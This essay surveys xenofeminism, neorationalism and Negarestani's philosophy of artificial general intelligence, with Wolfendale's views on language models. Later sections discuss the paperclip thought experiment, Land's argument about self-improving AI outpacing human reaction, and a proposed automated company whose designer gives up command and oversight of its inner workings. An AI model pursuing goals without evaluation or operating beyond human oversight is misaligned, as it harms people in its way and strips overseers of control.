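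Hester is more cautious in *The Quietus*. She regards do-it-yourself medicine as self-defence for people without better options, and compares it with the Del-Em, a device American feminists used for early abortions before *Roe v. Wade*. She adds that it can push institutions to change. Britain's Royal College of Psychiatrists, she says, came to acknowledge that patients would find hormones for themselves if doctors refused them, and its guidelines advise family doctors to prescribe some while patients wait for a specialist. But she wants patients to have accountable health care with trained staff, open to everyone, instead of continuing to treat themselves.

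The collective applies the same approach to housing. It argues that people confuse the home as a norm with the home as a fact, and calls the result "domestic realism". A flat with a small private kitchen suits a couple in which one person cooks. Residents could share workshops and equipment instead, but the existing alternatives have drawbacks. Communes withdraw from the economy, and single parents bear the economy's burdens several times over. The collective concludes that the buildings and the economy must change together.

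In *New Vectors from Xenofeminism*, Laboria Cuboniks commits itself to a "feminist inhumanism", which joins the rational and the natural in "a loop of constant revisability". The name and the constant revision both match Negarestani's 2014 position, and the text mentions him as an organiser of the school. The collective very probably drew on his work here, although it doesn't say so.

The collective does acknowledge Haraway's 1980s essay "Situated Knowledges". Haraway argued that everyone sees from a particular place and history, and that researchers who claim to be impartial are hiding theirs. They become more objective by accounting for it. The collective accepts this, but asks where exactly anyone is situated. A woman who sends a message from her kitchen in Madrid is using a phone made in factories on another continent, and her words may pass through servers under several governments.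 She can't perceive any of that and has to work it out by abstract reasoning. Reason therefore helps her to situate herself, and understanding her situation differently may help her change it.

The collective warns that just because engineers can build something doesn't mean they should, a caution that is hard to find in Negarestani's essay. It also concedes that some people, such as those with severe brain injuries, may lack the capacity to reason. Negarestani had left such people out, and the collective mentions them only in a parenthesis, without explaining what the rest of us owe them.

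### What Hester and Reed cite

The clearest stated debt to Negarestani is in *Sapience + Care*, where Hester quotes his remark that revising the human begins "by dissociating human significance from human glory" and writes that any xenofeminist approach to the posthuman must start there. On this view, humans can have special responsibilities without being specially precious. Humans, unlike pigeons, have devastated ecosystems and must answer for the damage, but this doesn't make them worth more than pigeons. Negarestani credits the writer Michael Ferrer with showing how people confuse human significance with human veneration.

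Hester also admits that the manifesto sided with the human without naming or examining that choice. Her citation therefore shows that she later found in Negarestani a justification for something the collective had already written, but it leaves open whether the six were working from his essay in 2014.

Hester then departs from Negarestani, who had made reason's main objective its own maintenance and growth. She pairs reason with care, borrowing Haraway's "response-ability", the capacity and obligation to respond. She also uses Bauer's argument that humans became alienated as soon as they could reason beyond their biological needs. Reasoning gives people some distance from their instincts and makes them responsible for what they do to each other and to other species. This gives reason a purpose outside itself, which avoids the worst difficulty in Negarestani's formula.

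More surprisingly, the notes to Reed (2017), *Xenophily and Computational Denaturalization*, never mention Negarestani. Reed had already worked with his development of Sellars in her 2016 talk at the New Centre's residency, and she often sounds like him in this paper. She wants people to loosen the hold of the given, calls for a collective subject that doesn't exist yet, and recommends abductive reasoning. Her notes do cite Brassier several times, along with Haraway, Hester, a podcast on Sellars and a handbook chapter on Peirce.

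Reed's main example comes from the media theorist Wendy Chun. Designers of online networks assume that people want to meet others like themselves, so they build networks that automatically steer users toward the familiar. Users rarely come across anything strange, so the networks have, in a distorted sense, overcome alienation. Reed sees little good in this and proposes designing networks around "xenophily", an attraction to the foreign. Her essay is good evidence that neorationalist ideas had reached the collective, but not that they came through Negarestani in particular.

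Hester's 2018 book *Xenofeminism* supports the same reading. It lists neorationalism as one of several ingredients of the project, alongside cyberfeminism, posthumanism, accelerationism, materialist feminism "and so on" (quoted in Heft's *Xenofeminism*, 2021).

### Race, colonial history and the word "alien"

At the Berlin launch, someone in the audience asked about the prefix "xeno", which many people know best from "xenophobia". Goh recalls that members answered awkwardly, saying that some of them were queer, trans or mothers and that all were white and from the Global North. Starting from that exchange, she argues that a collective which declares everyone alienated, and then asks for more alienation, hides how unevenly people suffer from it. "Alien" is still a term in American citizenship law, and slaveholders and colonial powers denied legal personhood to the people they ruled. The Martinican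 poet Aimé Césaire later called the Negritude movement "a struggle against alienation".

She also objects to reviving universal reason without addressing its history. Decolonial scholars such as Aníbal Quijano and Walter Mignolo hold that modern European thought and colonial violence developed together, and Goh doubts that a warning against Eurocentrism is enough to separate them. In Glass Bead's *inhumanism reason blackness feminism*, Power tentatively extends the manifesto's formula, asking whether science might also be a suspension of race, since race has no scientific basis. She immediately warns against neat parallels, rightly, since scientists helped invent the racial categories that later scientists discredited.

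Heft replies that a shared "we" needn't imply identical experience. The manifesto addresses "every human", and people can join if they recognise themselves in it. Heft concedes that anyone who claims to speak "as no one in particular" too often ends up endorsing the status quo, and thinks that critical race theory could probably reduce the whiteness Goh describes. But Heft also explains the "we" as the position of being Other because one is a woman, which is much narrower than "every human" and sets race aside again.

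Hester has a better answer in The Quietus. She calls the anxiety about universalism justified, and says that what used to pass for universal was a "bloated particularity", the white heterosexual male citizen of a rich country. She still wants "more universal universals", because people who campaign for human rights and equality rely on universal claims and capitalism already operates across the world. Her argument explains why feminists need a universal, but not how six white women can build one from below, and Goh's objection stands until people from elsewhere have helped build it.

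Goh's case against the prefix itself is weaker. Land also used it, writing of "xenodata" in a 1997 essay and including "xenosystems" in the web address of his later blog, Outside In. But a shared prefix proves little about Land's influence, just as the word "navigation" proves little about Negarestani's, and "hyperstition" is better evidence. The term "alienation" has also drawn criticism. The Marxist writer Jules Joanne Gleeson objects that it refers to a feature of class domination, which nobody should want more of. Heft answers, correctly, that the collective wants to abolish class and uses the term to mean estrangement from a supposedly authentic self. Even so, Fraser has since called the word "needlessly confusing".

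Goh also complains that the collective never makes clear what it means by technology, and mostly celebrates it despite the caveats. She finds the manifesto convincing on hormones but much less so on race and class. The collective mentions badly paid women in electronics factories and Ghanaian villages full of discarded devices, and calls such conditions "a target for elimination", but it doesn't say how to eliminate them. Hester can point to devices, guidelines and prescriptions when discussing hormones, and the factory workers need something equally definite.

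### Where a sense of injustice comes from

In *Artificial reason*, Newson (2026) reviews a book in which Wolfendale quotes the manifesto's closing slogan. Newson asks where our sense of injustice comes from if nature itself is unjust. In her example, hormones, the obvious reason for giving people access is that they promise to reduce distress and advance equality. The freedom to use a technology isn't enough to justify it, because Elon Musk's chatbot Grok gave its users the freedom to make pornographic images of real people. To support one technology and condemn the other, Newson argues, we need values that depend on the bodies, desires and societies we actually have. She says accelerationists can either admit that humans have a nature, though one that keeps changing, or declare humans radically free and accept that their moral commitments are arbitrary.

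The collective could accept a changing nature without giving up much. Its naturalism already allows that distress is a fact about bodies, and a doctor can treat a patient's distress as a reason to prescribe hormones without appealing to nature as a moral authority. But just before the slogan, the collective vows that nature shall never again be "a basis for any political justification whatsoever". Since the manifesto also holds that nature is all there is, this would rule out every possible basis, including the patient's distress. The collective needs the more modest claim that being natural doesn't make anything right.

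Negarestani's approach suggests another reply, that a rule is unjust when nobody can justify it to the people who live under it. This helps people discover injustice by arguing, but it doesn't explain why pain should count as an objection. Reasoners who felt nothing would have little to complain about, so sapience depends on sentience for some of its premises. Hester's "sapience + care" comes closer to an answer because it makes concern for others part of political reasoning from the start. However, she developed it years before Newson's review, to explain human responsibility for the planet.

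## Building general intelligence, in philosophy, art and AI politics

By 2014 Negarestani was already treating reasoning as something that materials other than the human body could carry out. In *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), he tries to work out how to build such a reasoner. The book's subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an artificial system with intelligence as broad as a human's. Negarestani adds that the system must be able to defend its claims with reasons. "Spirit" translates *Geist*, Hegel's word for mind as something people have together, through their language, institutions and history.

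Moynihan (2019), in *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist*, explains that a story holds together the book's 579 pages and many digressions. Negarestani imagines an infant robot called Kanzi and gives it one ability after another until it can think for itself. He named it after a real bonobo who learned artificial languages.

### Raising Kanzi

Negarestani starts from the claim that mind "is only what it does", a view philosophers call functionalism. A clock may run on a pendulum or a quartz crystal, because keeping time is what makes it a clock. In the same way, anything that did what a mind does would be a mind.

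The functions that matter most to Negarestani follow rules, and he denies that a description of physical processes can replace those rules. Suppose a child adds seven and five and gets thirteen. A neuroscientist could trace everything that happened in her brain without finding the mistake, because her answer is wrong only by the rules of arithmetic. Negarestani welcomes neuroscience but thinks it can't explain thoughts as moves made under rules. Moynihan stresses that Negarestani is distinguishing two ways of talking, so he isn't committed to a soul or any other extra ingredient.

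Reasoning is also social. If Kanzi says that the stove is off and its guardian points out that the red light is on, Kanzi has to withdraw the claim or explain that the light is faulty. If it had only its own inclinations to go by, whatever seemed right to it would be right. Damaging its hand on a hot stove could also correct a lone robot, but no one would be there to ask it for an explanation.

TripleAmpersand Journal's *Stupidity & Geist* (2019) identifies Negarestani's account of language as the book's most novel contribution. Negarestani thinks that interaction is itself a kind of computation, whereas on the standard picture, which goes back to Alan Turing, a computer takes an input, works on it in isolation and returns an output. He draws on ludics, the French logician Jean-Yves Girard's theory of proofs as strategies in a dialogue. One side makes a move, the other tests it, and they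 continue until one gives up. A claim's meaning shows in how it fares against these tests. Kanzi's sentence about the stove gets its meaning from the exchanges it can start, about the light, the bulb and whether the pan is safe to touch. Kanzi may begin with only rules for combining words, but the words acquire meaning as other speakers hold Kanzi to what it says.

This is the weakest step. Two share-trading programs also respond and adjust to each other, but nobody treats their bids as claims. Something more is needed to turn mutual adjustment into mutual criticism. The reviewer in TripleAmpersand Journal still has to ask, "How exactly do normative judgements emerge?" The reviewer also thinks that someone who treats mind as computation should say more about undecidability, the proven fact that no program can settle certain questions.

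Moynihan reports that Negarestani expects human-level intelligence to arise only in a "multi-agent system", and that he develops a suggestion of Turing's into a curriculum for bringing up a child-AGI, Kanzi. If Negarestani is right, engineers can't simply switch a general intelligence on. But the need for an upbringing is in tension with his premise that mind is only what it does. If that premise is true, an engineer who copied the adult Kanzi would have a second mind that had never had a childhood, and could make a million such copies after a single upbringing.

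A possible reply draws on Moynihan, who treats having a mind as a status that has to be earned, like citizenship, rather than as a natural kind. An exact copy of a citizen wouldn't automatically have a vote. But on this view, function alone isn't enough for having a mind, because other people also have to recognise that status.

Negarestani is dismissive of fears of superintelligence, such as the famous thought experiment about a machine that turns everything into paperclips because that is its goal. He thinks such stories follow from defining intelligence as the efficient pursuit of a goal, when a real general intelligence could ask whether the goal was any good. A review on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Reza Negarestani's Intelligence and Spirit*, points out that he says little about deep learning and doesn't engage with arguments about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do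 what people intend. The omission matters because a machine could do great harm without being intelligent in his sense.

### New York, July 2016

Negarestani had presented much of this two years earlier, at the New Centre's summer residency in New York. The residency was called "#AGI", which the organisers also expanded as "Accelerate General Intellect", after "general intellect", Marx's phrase for a society's shared knowledge. Negarestani, Wolfendale and Reed formed a panel at the Future of Mind conference, and the live-blogger for e-flux Conversations paraphrased their talks.

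Negarestani told the audience that anyone who wants human-level AI should design environments in which many agents interact and have to correct each other. Wolfendale asked what "general" means. The first AI researchers wrote programs that manipulated symbols by logical rules, and mistook this one narrow part of general intelligence for all of it. He thought researchers who skipped the question would repeat the mistake with some other part.

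Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, then wondered whether Lojban was already an early example of what Negarestani wanted. Lojban is a constructed language with a small community of speakers, and its grammar is based on predicate logic, the standard logic of "all", "some" and "not". Wolfendale doubted it, because he didn't see where Lojban's words got their content. If speakers learn the Lojban word for "dog" through English, its meaning still comes from English, even though the logic is new. Negarestani answered that predicate logic can reproduce the results of conversation but not the process that produces them, for which he preferred ludics.

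Reed was more interested in who would own such minds than in how to build them. Earlier speakers had talked enthusiastically about Google as a first infrastructure for extending human intelligence. She said this disturbed her, and asked whether people could trust Google with parts of their minds and how they would hold it responsible. She also asked who would upload themselves when four billion people had no access to a computer. Then she played a lecture in a synthetic voice. Someone in the audience suggested free software and open hardware. A participant named Mo thought AI itself could produce fairer systems that would outcompete the existing ones.

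Her question is hard for Negarestani to answer because raising Kanzi would take money and machines, and whoever paid for them could choose the curriculum. Eden Medina, who spoke at the same residency about Chile's attempt in the early 1970s to manage its economy by computer, raised a related danger. Workers who put their knowledge into a machine may find the machine harder to bargain with or strike against than a manager.

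Land's talk that week, "Anthropol", was about "Friendly AI", the project of making superintelligent machines safe for humans. He called it a military project disguised as civilian research. He assumed that an AI might improve itself faster than people could react, and that nobody could identify in advance the point at which this would begin. If so, people could only stop it before it started, so "Only a nonevent counts as a win". Anthropol is his name for the resulting security force, whose target doesn't exist yet. The live-blogger added that any philosophy of what makes us human also belongs to Anthropol, because it is a way of checking identities, like the website prompt "Prove you're not a robot."

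The last point is fair to some extent, since Negarestani sets an entrance test. But he wants machines to pass it, while Land's security force wants to stop them from ever existing. Land's argument also depends heavily on how fast he assumes AI will improve. If it improves over years, through a series of systems that can be tested, people have many chances to intervene and don't need to treat every laboratory as a battlefield.

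### From e-flux to Glass Bead

Artists and curators could read the thesis in *What Is Philosophy?*, Negarestani's two-part essay for e-flux. In the second part he describes AGI as thought that uses itself as raw material. He takes the idea of a recipe from Sellars's reading of Plato. A recipe sets out what you ought to do in given circumstances if you want to make a certain thing. For example, if you want bread and the kitchen is cold, you ought to let the dough rise for longer. The advice is true or false, so people can dispute and improve it. In the recipe for a good life, the mind is both the cook and one of the ingredients. As people learn how thinking works, they also learn how to make it out of something else, which for Negarestani could be a social system as well as a machine.

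He also proposes a test to replace Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. His test requires a general intelligence to conceive of an intelligence better than itself and try to bring it about. The test also applies to humans. Negarestani tells us to "liberate that which liberates itself from you", and says that a species able to recognise the good should speed up the arrival of its successor. He adds that this successor need not be benevolent.

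This is a lot to ask, because parents may hope that their daughter will surpass them but don't owe their help to whatever she becomes. Negarestani needs "better" to mean better for reasons that people could examine and accept. Otherwise he is asking them to make way for something merely stronger, a position of Land's that he later attacked. He still kept the essay's approach and some of its wording in the book, and in both he denies that AGI is "a pure vogue".

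Negarestani also helped open Glass Bead's public programme in April 2014, a year before the platform's launch. He and the mathematician Guerino Mazzola gave talks at e-flux, which Glass Bead's *Navigating Epistemologies* documents. Negarestani described the mind as a set of practices for crossing terrain without a map or compass, and as an "expanding constructible edifice". Glass Bead also held radio workshops at the Museum of Modern Art with artists' groups, including W.A.G.E., which campaigns for artists to get paid. Negarestani didn't supply Glass Bead's aims, which were already set out when the organisers invited both speakers to relate their work to them.

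Glass Bead later published an essay from *Long Short Term Memory* (2017), an artist's book made with neural networks. The title names a type of network that learns which parts of a sequence to remember and which to forget. The artist fed random numbers into an untrained one and printed its output as intensities of light. A second network enlarged the pictures, which show smooth gradients, bulbous growths and fibrous strands. A third learned to produce philosophical-sounding claims from theoretical writing on computation and mathematics, which it processed as individual characters rather than words. The artist calls its output "entirely devoid of semantics but rich in syntax".

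In the essay, the artist asks how far such a network is from reasoning. Brandom contrasts someone who has concepts with a thermostat, or a pigeon trained to peck at a colour. All of them respond to differences, but only the concept user can offer "it's red" as a reason for something else. The artist places the AI of 2017 at the lowest level, with the pigeon, and suggests that networks might advance by developing languages among themselves. This is very close to *Intelligence and Spirit*, which came out a year later. But the essay's main text refers to Brandom and Sellars and never names Negarestani, so both writers could have started from the same reading.

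The artist also uses mathematics to argue that human reason can't set the limits of machine reason. The argument starts with a list of every meaningful statement in a language. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that any set has more subsets than members, so three statements already give eight possible selections. If each selection counts as a further statement, no list can be complete. But this gives machines no advantage over people, because most selections from an infinite list have no finite description, so neither a person nor a machine could state them.

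Chatonsky, an artist who works with AI, is a better example of someone in the art world who explicitly draws on Negarestani. *Une finitude inhumaine / An Inhuman Finitude* cites both *Intelligence and Spirit* and Negarestani's 2025 polemic, and adopts his view of the human as a project of construction.

### Wolfendale on freedom and language models

Urbanomic's *The Revenge of Reason* (2025) collects fifteen years of Wolfendale's essays, with a preface by Brassier, and presents neorationalism as a distinct philosophical path. The book's central subject is autonomy, which Wolfendale takes from Kant and defines as choosing one's own goals. For example, a navigation app can find the fastest way to the hospital, but the driver chooses the goal of visiting her father there.

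Wolfendale gave the website Rorotoko the example of Jonathan Gorard, a mathematical physicist who had always been the cleverest person in the room until another student instantly saw the answer to a problem that had defeated him. Gorard realised he wasn't who he had thought he was, and felt free to drop pure mathematics for applied problems he liked better. Wolfendale thinks that freedom consists in revising oneself like this, and that there is no true self to find.

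Georgie Newson reconstructs the rest of the argument in *Artificial reason*. Choosing goals requires judging what one ought to do. Such judgements require reasoning, which requires language. People can extend language without limit, so they never reach a goal that is beyond question. Since other materials could support the same practice, an AGI would be as autonomous as any human. Wolfendale thinks existing AI systems lack this autonomy because their designers set their goals. He told Rorotoko that he is "a computationalist at heart", though he rejects the popular picture of the mind as software running on the brain.

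Peter Wolfendale reviewed Leif Weatherby's *Language Machines* on his blog, Deontologistics. In the review he recalls coming across Word2Vec, an early program that represents words as lists of numbers based on the words that appear near them. He thought it vindicated the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, for whom a word's value depends on its relations to other words. But Newson reports from the same review that Wolfendale doesn't think language models make inferences. In his view, they mimic the relations between words, like trained parrots, without grasping what the words mean.

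Newson argues that if language makes reasoning possible, a chatbot should be more rational than a dog or a newborn baby. Wolfendale could answer that reasoning needs a particular architecture, which brains have and language models lack, but then we couldn't identify reasoners by whether they talk. His confidence that no animal reasons, which he relies on even to argue against vegetarianism, would then look unfounded. Newson points out that some scientists working on predictive processing, a theory of the brain that Wolfendale likes, attribute a minimal form of evaluation to all living things. On their view, a slime mould creeping toward glucose is treating it as good. She would prefer to place creatures on a continuum of autonomy.

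Wolfendale could escape the first half of the dilemma by saying that using language involves answering for what one says as well as producing sentences. This wouldn't help him much with animals, because it gives him a reason to deny that dogs make claims but no reason to deny that they have interests, which is what matters for vegetarianism.

Newson also doubts that Wolfendale's idea of freedom leads to the left. Wolfendale says that people's ability to understand and change themselves depends partly on doing so collectively. A right accelerationist could reply that this dependence is one more natural obstacle to remove. Wolfendale's answer, of sorts, is that we should care about everyone's freedom, whatever else we want, but Newson replies that this only gives the good a new name.

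Wolfendale was more concrete when he spoke to Rorotoko about liberalism. He argued that choosing takes attention, and that people who have to make many trivial choices have little left for deciding how to live. That is a good argument for giving people time and security as well as rights. But a rich person can buy time and security, so he still has to show why society should provide them for everyone.

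### Valid proofs and commitment

Mathematics offers a clear test of the parrot comparison, because a computer can check a proof step by step. Suppose a language model proves a new theorem about prime numbers, and the proof passes every check in Lean, a programming language designed for checking proofs.

Nobody has stated this proof before, so producing it isn't parroting. If Wolfendale means that language models can't validly infer new conclusions, one such proof would refute him.

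He cares about more than validity, though. Lean also handles every inference in the proof correctly, and nobody thinks it understands prime numbers. The comparison shows that correct steps alone can't settle whether the model understands them. It doesn't show that the model understands nothing, because finding a proof takes far more than checking one. Wolfendale's question about Lojban applies here too. The lines of Lean are about prime numbers because mathematicians have agreed on what the definitions stand for.

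Someone who announces a theorem also has to answer for its proof by dealing with objections, withdrawing the theorem if a definition turns out to be wrong, and warning colleagues who relied on it. A model can defend a step when someone questions it and admit a mistake, and both are part of the practice of giving reasons. But an author also has to stand by the admission afterwards, which Lean can't check. Wolfendale would do better to drop the word "mimicry" and argue about commitment.

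### Negarestani's revision

Negarestani made a similar distinction in October 2026, in TripleAmpersand Journal's *A Darkness unto Itself*. He writes that *Intelligence and Spirit* was about rational agency, which requires commitments that others can criticise. He still holds that as the criterion for a general intelligence, but he no longer thinks the book's story of development describes where current AI is likely to go. In today's systems, he says, "operational agency can intensify without the rational integration" that he associates with sapience, so machines may become able to do more and more without growing up as Kanzi did.

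This is a substantial concession, although he presents it as a clarification. The paperclip story is about a powerful system that never evaluates whether its goal is any good. He had treated the story as a misunderstanding of intelligence, and he can still say that such a machine wouldn't be intelligent in his sense, but it would still be dangerous to the people in its way.

The essay builds on his paper "Deep Objects, Broken Metabolism", which is about what happens to agency when organisations do the thinking, too fast and in too many specialised parts for any individual to follow. He argues that agency doesn't belong to a species. An intelligence has agency to the extent that it can work out which of its conditions are accidents of history and which it depends on, and can then change the accidental ones without breaking anything that depends on them. It also has to keep reproducing the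 abilities this takes, a process he calls metabolism. For example, doctors at a hospital might keep the formal right to overrule its diagnostic software but lose the ability to decide for themselves, because nobody has taught them to diagnose without it for twenty years. Negarestani thinks whole societies could end up in this position.

Negarestani was responding to a proposal for an extreme case, a company with no people inside that would decide for itself what to make, how and why. In *The Superdark Factory*, Jay (2026) announced a paper about such a company, written with Marek Poliks, Roberto Alonso Trillo, Ty Dunn and Hugh Scott-Douglas. Jay had earlier taught a New Centre course on automated organisations. According to Negarestani, the designer in the paper first sets the conditions under which the factory organises itself, then gives up command of what happens inside. Afterwards the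 designer deals with the factory only at its boundary, through a charter that the factory can help to revise. Jay and colleagues accept that nobody will be able to see what happens inside. A governor who insisted on seeing would limit the factory to things people already "know how to want".

Negarestani admires the boldness of this but rejects one of its main inferences. The proposers argue that because outsiders can't usefully describe the factory, no part of it should be able to model the whole either, so its identity has to come from outside. He replies that a system can revise itself with only partial self-knowledge. Nobody in a hospital could describe all of it, yet the pharmacists know which wards depend on them and can change how they order drugs. He adds that the proposers can't treat the boundary the designer drew on the first day as permanent, because they themselves define a machine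 by its relations, and those will change as it runs.

Negarestani thinks the designer really can't dictate what the factory becomes, so he finds it too simple to say, as some readers will suspect, that the designer is only pretending to give up control. He still finds an imbalance between them, since the designer helped decide what the factory was before the factory could take part in the decision.
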